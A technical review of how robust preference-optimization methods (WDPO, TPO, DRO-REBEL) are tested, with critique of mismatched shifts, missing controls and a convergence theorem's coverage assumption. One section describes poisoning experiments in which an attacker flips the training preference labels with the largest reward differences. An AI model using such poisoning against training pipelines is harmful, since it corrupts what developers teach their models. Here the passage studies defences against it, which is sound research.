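A fair test of a robust model changes the data only in ways included in the ball used for training. If the ball includes small rewordings, the test should use reworded text, and if it includes label flips, the test should use judges who disagree with the original annotators. Most published tests of WDPO, TPO and DRO-REBEL either change something that was not varied in training or make changes larger than the ball's radius.

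| Test | What changes at test time | What training varied | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO, emotion mixtures | how much anger and fear count | embeddings of the text | no |
| WDPO, ArmoRM objectives | which quality the score measures | embeddings of the text | no |
| WDPO, Open LLM Leaderboard | the whole task | embeddings of the text | no |
| TPO, group shift | shares of six groups | group weights | right kind, too large |
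| TPO, synonyms | one word of the prompt | prompt embeddings | right kind, probably too large |
| TPO, preference shift | how much anger and fear count | label probability on each record | right kind, too large on single records |
| DRO-REBEL, human comparisons | prompts, responses and judges | embeddings of the text | partial |

A good result outside the ball still matters to a developer, but something other than the ball may have produced it.

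### Emotion mixtures

Xu and colleagues had a GPT-2 model complete short social-media texts and a second GPT-2 model score them for five emotions. The reward was $\alpha$ times the anger score plus $1-\alpha$ times the fear score. They trained on labels from $\alpha=0.1$, which mostly rewards fear, and evaluated the models at other values of $\alpha$. In a second version, the reward multiplied powers of the two scores instead of adding them. DPO did best near $\alpha=0.1$ and got worse as the weight moved toward anger, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. They show these results as curves without error margins.

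With the additive reward, each curve contains only two facts about a model. If its texts have an average anger score $A$ and an average fear score $F$, its average reward is

$$\alpha A+(1-\alpha)F,$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$. A model with $F=0.8$ and $A=0.1$ gets 0.73 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.17 at $\alpha=0.9$. A model with both scores at 0.45 gets 0.45 everywhere and looks perfectly robust, although it may simply have learned less about fear. Plotting the starting model on the same axes would help to tell these cases apart. If its line is also flat, WDPO may owe its stability to having moved less from the start.

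In their repeat of this test, Sahu and Wells drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, using scores between 0 and 1 as rewards. Two rewards differ by at most 1, so the text with the higher reward wins at most 73% of the time. If one text is pure fear and the other pure anger, the fearful text wins 69% of the time at $\alpha=0.1$ and 27% at $\alpha=1$. If the texts are held fixed and flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.42 around the label distribution would contain the whole shift. WDPO as trained keeps the labels fixed, so no value of its coefficient corresponds to a given amount of this shift.

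Sahu and Wells measured the reward on 64 held-out prompts and found that WDPO improved only modestly on DPO. The Wasserstein version of REBEL did better. The most stable method was a version of REBEL that uses the chi-squared divergence. Like KLDPO, it only reweights the observed records.

### ArmoRM objectives and the leaderboard

ArmoRM is a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on labels based on three pairs of these qualities, one pair at a time. They then tested each model on five measures, most of which they had not used to label its training data. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five.

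One training pair, correctness and helpfulness, was also among the five test measures, so WDPO did better than DPO even on the qualities that its labels rewarded. An exact worst-case method normally loses some performance on its training distribution in exchange for protection elsewhere. The gain here suggests instead that DPO had overfitted and that the penalty reduced the overfitting.

The Open LLM Leaderboard measures six skills, including following explicit instructions (IFEval) and hard mathematics (MATH), but contains no preference comparisons. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, DPO scored 0.55 on IFEval, WDPO 0.62 and KLDPO 0.74. On the other five tasks, WDPO scored within 0.02 of DPO. Xu and colleagues give no error bars. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.02, and differences between training runs add to that.

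They also compared WDPO with DPO on LLaMA-3.2-1B at several stages of training. The last column is the unweighted average of the six published scores.

| Method, LLaMA-3.2-1B | IFEval | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, epoch 2 | 0.48 | 0.283 |
| DPO, epoch 4 | 0.48 | 0.275 |
| DPO, epoch 6 | 0.48 | 0.272 |
| WDPO, coefficient 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.283 |
| WDPO, coefficient 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.292 |
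| KLDPO, temperature 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.293 |

Stopping DPO at epoch 2 instead of epoch 6 raises its average by 0.012. WDPO with the smaller coefficient only matches the early-stopped model, and with the larger coefficient it averages 0.008 higher.

The DPO baselines for the larger models look unusually weak. The 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 0.62 on IFEval and 0.03 on MATH. When Jian and Yang trained the same base model with DPO on other data, it scored 0.754 and 0.195. One possible cause is $\beta$, which was 0.01 for the weak baseline and 0.1 for Jian and Yang's model. A lower $\beta$ lets the trained model drift farther from the reference model, so an extra penalty has more damage to prevent.

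Jian and Yang also trained WDPO in their own setup, on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Its IFEval score was 47.9 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for DPO, and its average over the six tasks was 28.0, compared with 28.3. WDPO's advantage on the leaderboard therefore depends on the setup, but $\beta$ may not fully explain the different results, because the training data, learning rate and number of epochs also differ between the two papers.

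### TPO's four shifts

Jian and Yang built a more detailed test from the same emotion texts. For each prompt, they sampled eight completions, scored them with a reward of 20% anger and 80% fear, and paired the best with the worst. They sorted the data into six groups by clustering embeddings, then tested on four shifts. The group shift makes all six groups equally common, the prompt shift replaces a word with a synonym, and the preference shift changes the reward to 80% anger and 20% fear. The fourth shift combines the other three.

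The tables give the percentage of comparisons that each model ranks correctly, first on average and then in the group where it does worst.

| Shift, Qwen2.5-0.5B | DPO | WDPO | TPO, prompts only | TPO, labels only | TPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.87 / 77.78 | 84.87 / 84.13 | 85.93 / 83.77 | 85.64 / 78.28 | 86.95 / 85.12 |
| Groups | 81.80 / 76.15 | 82.72 / 78.90 | 82.84 / 80.43 | 82.77 / 77.98 | 84.61 / 81.65 |
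| Synonyms | 83.17 / 76.98 | 85.08 / 82.20 | 84.69 / 81.05 | 84.30 / 79.75 | 85.47 / 82.56 |
| Preferences | 82.93 / 78.16 | 84.01 / 81.46 | 85.02 / 83.03 | 83.28 / 79.99 | 85.44 / 82.34 |
| All three | 82.60 / 76.40 | 84.21 / 78.76 | 84.37 / 79.65 | 83.24 / 76.11 | 85.25 / 79.94 |

| Shift, LLaMA-3.2-1B | DPO | WDPO | TPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.75 / 86.19 | 87.53 / 84.17 | 90.57 / 87.55 |
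| Groups | 88.23 / 83.44 | 87.24 / 80.86 | 89.11 / 83.50 |
| Synonyms | 87.81 / 85.43 | 87.78 / 85.82 | 89.14 / 86.70 |
| Preferences | 86.91 / 81.42 | 85.28 / 79.73 | 88.25 / 81.31 |
| All three | 87.44 / 82.61 | 86.71 / 81.16 | 88.31 / 83.19 |

Under the preference shift, WDPO has higher average accuracy than DPO on Qwen but lower on LLaMA. On Qwen, the version of TPO that moves only prompts has higher average accuracy than the version that flips only labels, although the test changes how responses are judged but not the prompts. Each of these gaps is between two and three standard errors, estimated from three training runs, which are too few to make any of the gaps conclusive.

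The worst-group figures are noisier because the smallest group makes up 3% of the unshifted data. In a test set of 2,000 comparisons, that group would have 60, so each one would change the group's accuracy by 1.7 points.

Jian and Yang do not compare the size of these shifts with their radii, but their settings allow a rough check. The training groups have shares of 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3%, and the test weights them equally. The total variation distance between the training and test mixtures is 0.32, while the largest group radius they tried was 0.2, so the uniform mixture lies outside every group ball in their search.

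The preference shift also lies outside the label balls. Under a fixed reward, each verdict either stays the same or reverses completely, and a ball with a separate budget of 0.2 per record contains no complete reversal. A pooled budget could contain the shift if few verdicts changed, and few seem to have changed. DPO's accuracy on Qwen falls by 3.9 points, as it would if about 5% of the verdicts reversed at random. A likely reason so few changed is that texts expressing neither emotion score badly under both rewards.

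The preference shift may also have changed which responses are compared. If each test pair is the best and worst of eight completions under the new reward, many pairs differ from those the old reward would have selected. TPO holds response pairs fixed, so its ball does not cover that change.

A separate experiment on poisoned data is a better match for TPO's label budget. Jian and Yang used only the label part of TPO, swapped the two responses in 10% to 40% of the training pairs, and tested on clean comparisons. When the pairs were chosen at random, TPO generally beat DPO, but rDPO, a method that corrects for a known rate of random flips, did best. When an attacker instead chose the pairs with the largest reward differences, TPO did best at the higher poisoning rates.

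This result is expected from a penalty on large margins, which limits how strongly the model can fit a false label. But TPO's label loss equals ordinary label smoothing at every positive margin, so the experiment needs DPO with smoothed labels as a baseline.

### Synonyms, where the text really changes

The synonym test of Jian and Yang changes the text but keeps the judging rule the same, so it is the closest match to a penalty on embeddings. The test is mild because it changes at most one word of the four-token prompt, and only if that word is "feel", "happy", "sad", "angry", "afraid" or "love".

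WDPO's accuracy barely changes under this shift, going from 84.87 to 85.08 on Qwen and from 87.53 to 87.78 on LLaMA, while DPO's falls by 3.7 and 0.9 points. WDPO is therefore more accurate than DPO on reworded prompts with Qwen, but with LLaMA it started out less accurate, so both methods score about 87.8.

Replacing even one word with a synonym may be a larger change than training allowed. LLaMA-3.2-1B represents each token by 2,048 numbers. If these are typically around 0.02 in size, two unrelated tokens are about 1.3 apart, roughly nine times the largest displacement that TPO permits. Synonyms are probably closer together, and a developer can measure the distance directly. If it exceeds TPO's limit, training can help only if the lower sensitivity it produces inside the ball carries over to text outside it.

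The test also omits the edits that matter most when choosing a distance between responses, such as adding "not" or changing a number. A model could pass by ignoring all small changes in wording, including those that should reverse its preference. A complete test would pair each synonym substitution with an equally small edit that changes which response is better, and check that only the second edit changes the model's preference.

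### Human comparisons as a distant test

Sahu and Wells also tested a larger change. They trained on responses scored by ArmoRM and tested on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons by human annotators, so the prompts, responses and judges all differed from those in training. A model wins a comparison if its margin favors the response the annotator chose.

| Method | LLaMA-3.2-1B, wins (%) | LLaMA-3-8B, wins (%) |
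|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, not robust | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

Adding the Wasserstein penalty gains 1.4 and 1.3 points for DPO, and 2.3 and 1.9 for REBEL. The gains for DPO are smaller than the stated error margins. All the methods are tested on the same pairs, so counting the pairs on which two models disagree would give a more precise comparison. Replacing DPO with REBEL, without any robustness penalty, gains 1.7 and 2.1 points, more than the Wasserstein penalty adds to DPO.

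The two reweighting versions beat the Wasserstein version in every column, though the KL version does so only narrowly for REBEL. They do better even though the test consists entirely of new text and they cannot add new text to the training data. The ability to move text therefore does not explain why robust training helps here.

### Robustness or general regularization

Many forms of regularization, such as a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model or a shorter training run, can improve results on unfamiliar data by keeping a model from relying on chance patterns in its training set. A Wasserstein penalty may work the same way, in which case the choice of transport cost would hardly matter.

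If training protects a model against a shift, its gains should appear mainly under that shift, while a generally better-trained model should also improve on unshifted data. The table gives the gain in average accuracy from DPO to full TPO for the four models Jian and Yang tested.

| Model | No shift | Groups | Synonyms | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.1 | +2.8 | +2.3 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
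| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.1 | +3.5 | +3.0 | +6.2 | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +5.3 | +6.3 | +4.9 | +4.6 | +5.2 |

On the Qwen models, TPO's gains over DPO appear mostly under shift, as expected if TPO is robust. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the gain is largest without any shift. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the gain is about 5 points in every setting, but the DPO baseline is less accurate than on the smaller LLaMA model, so TPO may be making up for a poorly tuned baseline.

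The single-part versions of TPO allow a more direct check. If the cost matters, the prompt-only version should have its largest advantage over the label-only version when the prompts change. On Qwen, its advantage is 0.4 points under the synonym shift and 1.7 under the preference shift. On LLaMA, it trails by 0.3 points under the synonym shift and by 0.1 under the preference shift. Both results are the reverse of the prediction, although the difference on LLaMA is too small to mean much.

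The small prompt displacement raises the same doubt. TPO moves each prompt by 0.001 times its gradient, which to first order corresponds to a WDPO coefficient of 0.0005. This is a tenth of the smaller coefficient Xu and colleagues report, and it applies only to prompt tokens.

The comparison between WDPO and DPO suggests the opposite. On Qwen, WDPO leads DPO by 1.9 points under synonyms and by 1.1 under the preference shift. On LLaMA, the two are level under synonyms, and WDPO trails by 1.6 points under the preference shift. On both models, WDPO does best relative to DPO on the synonym test, the only test that changes just the text. This is the best evidence so far that the geometry of the penalty has some effect, but it rests on three runs per model.

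General regularization explains more of the results. It accounts for the success of the reweighting methods, the gains on unshifted data and WDPO's poor performance when $\beta$ is higher. The transport cost may also have an effect, but no published experiment isolates it.

### Controls that would separate the two

A method with a poor transport cost can outperform one with a good cost if its penalty is stronger. Before comparing costs, a developer should therefore tune every method until the models have the same average margin on ordinary held-out data. These methods should include DPO with a higher $\beta$ and DPO with label smoothing.

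Training a control model with a scrambled transport cost would test whether the designer's choice of cost matters. If the designer's cost forbids changes to numbers and negations, the control's cost would forbid changes to as many randomly chosen tokens. If both models do equally well on reworded text and detect changed doses equally often, protecting numbers and negations was no better than protecting random tokens.

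To control for early stopping, the developer should save the DPO model at regular intervals and compare the robust model with the checkpoint that has the same average margin. Xu and colleagues compared several DPO epochs on the leaderboard, but this control matters more in the preference-shift tests.

The random-noise control moves the embeddings by the same distance as the robust method but in a random direction. For a 200-token response in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the input has about 410,000 coordinates, and a random direction typically has only about 1/640 of its length along the gradient. To first order, the noise therefore raises the loss far less than the worst-case movement, which raises it as fast as possible. If training with random noise gives the same accuracy under shift as robust training, the search for a harmful direction is unnecessary.

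TPO draws a separate batch from every group at each step, unlike ordinary DPO code. Running TPO with all three radii set to zero would show whether this sampling explains part of the gain.

The test should include shifts of known size inside the ball, at its edge and well beyond it. With a pooled label budget of 0.05 and a flip cost of 1, reversing 2%, 5% and 20% of the verdicts produces these three cases. For text, one can replace words with checked synonyms in a growing share of the records and compute the transport distance each time, using the same cost as in training.

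We can test robustness to shifts inside the ball without comparing the model to one trained by another method. If training ends with an average loss of 0.50 and the penalty adds 0.03 for the worst case, the loss under any shift inside the ball should be at most 0.53, apart from sampling error. A loss of 0.60 would mean that the penalty underestimates the worst case.

The developer can measure the tradeoff most clearly by training one model against text changes and another against label flips, at equal strength, and then testing both models on both shifts.

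| | Reworded text | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against text changes | $a$ | $b$ |
| Trained against label flips | $c$ | $d$ |

The quantity $(a-c)-(b-d)$ is positive if each model does best on its own shift, and it should be close to zero if both penalties only regularize. Jian and Yang tested two versions of TPO without matching the strength of the penalties, and their results give −1.4 on Qwen and −0.2 on LLaMA.

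Three training runs are too few for this comparison. If each accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs and the four averages are independent, about 22 runs per method reduce the standard error to 0.3, which is enough to detect a one-point difference reliably. Testing the same models on both shifts will usually reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the variation between runs cancels.

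### What the convergence theorem says about the cost

Theory cannot fill this gap. For log-linear models, Xu and colleagues compare the robust parameters $\hat\theta$ learned from $n$ records with the ideal robust parameters $\theta^W$, which one would get from unlimited data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^W\rVert^2\le\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

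The constants $K$ and $\gamma$ depend only on $\beta$ and on $B$, the maximum allowed norm of the parameter vector, and not on the metric or the radius. The bound shows only that training approaches the ideal robust model, not that this model performs well under any real shift.

The cost enters through $\lambda$, which measures data coverage. Let $v$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, as before. The theorem assumes that

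$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(u^\top v)^2\big]\ge\lambda>0$$

for every direction $u$ of length 1 and every distribution $P$ in the ball. In other words, the two responses must keep differing in every feature direction, even in the worst case.

A large enough budget makes this impossible. Turning the chosen response of a record into a copy of the rejected one makes $v=0$. Let $D$ be the average distance between the two responses in a record. At order 1, a budget of $\rho$ below $D$ is enough to do this to a share $\rho/D$ of every record's mass, which leaves coverage of at most

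$$\lambda\le\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{D}\Big)\lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the coverage of the nominal distribution. At $\rho=D/2$, the bound is at least twice as large as it would be with the nominal coverage. At $\rho=D$, the ball contains a distribution in which every pair consists of two identical responses, so $\lambda$ would have to be zero and the theorem no longer applies. Swapping the responses in every pair would take twice that budget, so coverage fails well before the ball can reverse every preference.

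Robust DPO also stops learning at that point, for any kind of model. When the two responses are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the parameters are, so every model has a worst-case loss of at least $\log 2$. The reference model has a loss of exactly $\log 2$ on every record, so leaving the model untrained already minimizes the worst-case loss.

Coverage in a single direction can disappear at a much smaller budget. Suppose only 2% of the pairs differ in whether a response states a dose, and the two responses in those pairs are 0.5 apart. Replacing one response with a copy of the other in each of these pairs requires a budget of $0.02\times0.5=0.01$. A transport cost that assigns a large value to such edits preserves coverage, but so does one that forbids every change to a response. The theorem is therefore a reason to use small balls, but it doesn't help choose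 which changes they should contain.

The bound is also very loose. Because $v$ has length at most 2, $\lambda$ is at most $4/d$ with $d$ features. Two parameter vectors of length at most $B=1$ are at most 2 apart. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem improves on that trivial limit only with more than about 1.7 million records for 10 features, or about 70 billion for 2,048.

Sahu and Wells point out that this dependence on dimension is hidden in $\lambda$. They also find a gap in the proof, which applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters that depend on the data. Their analysis of DRO-REBEL closes the gap with a bound that holds for all parameters at once and includes the dimension explicitly. Under further conditions, they prove that the squared error shrinks faster, roughly as $d/n$.

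Both later methods still assume coverage. Jian and Yang require it at the worst-case prompts and for every allowed mixture of groups. TPO keeps the response pairs fixed, so the worst case cannot replace one response with a copy of the other, but moving the prompt could still make their features more similar.

DRO-REBEL needs coverage in every round, on responses the current model has just written. If a model gives one answer to a prompt 90% of the time, both responses in a pair will be that answer 81% of the time. Coverage can therefore shrink as the model's responses concentrate on one answer, even when the radius is zero.
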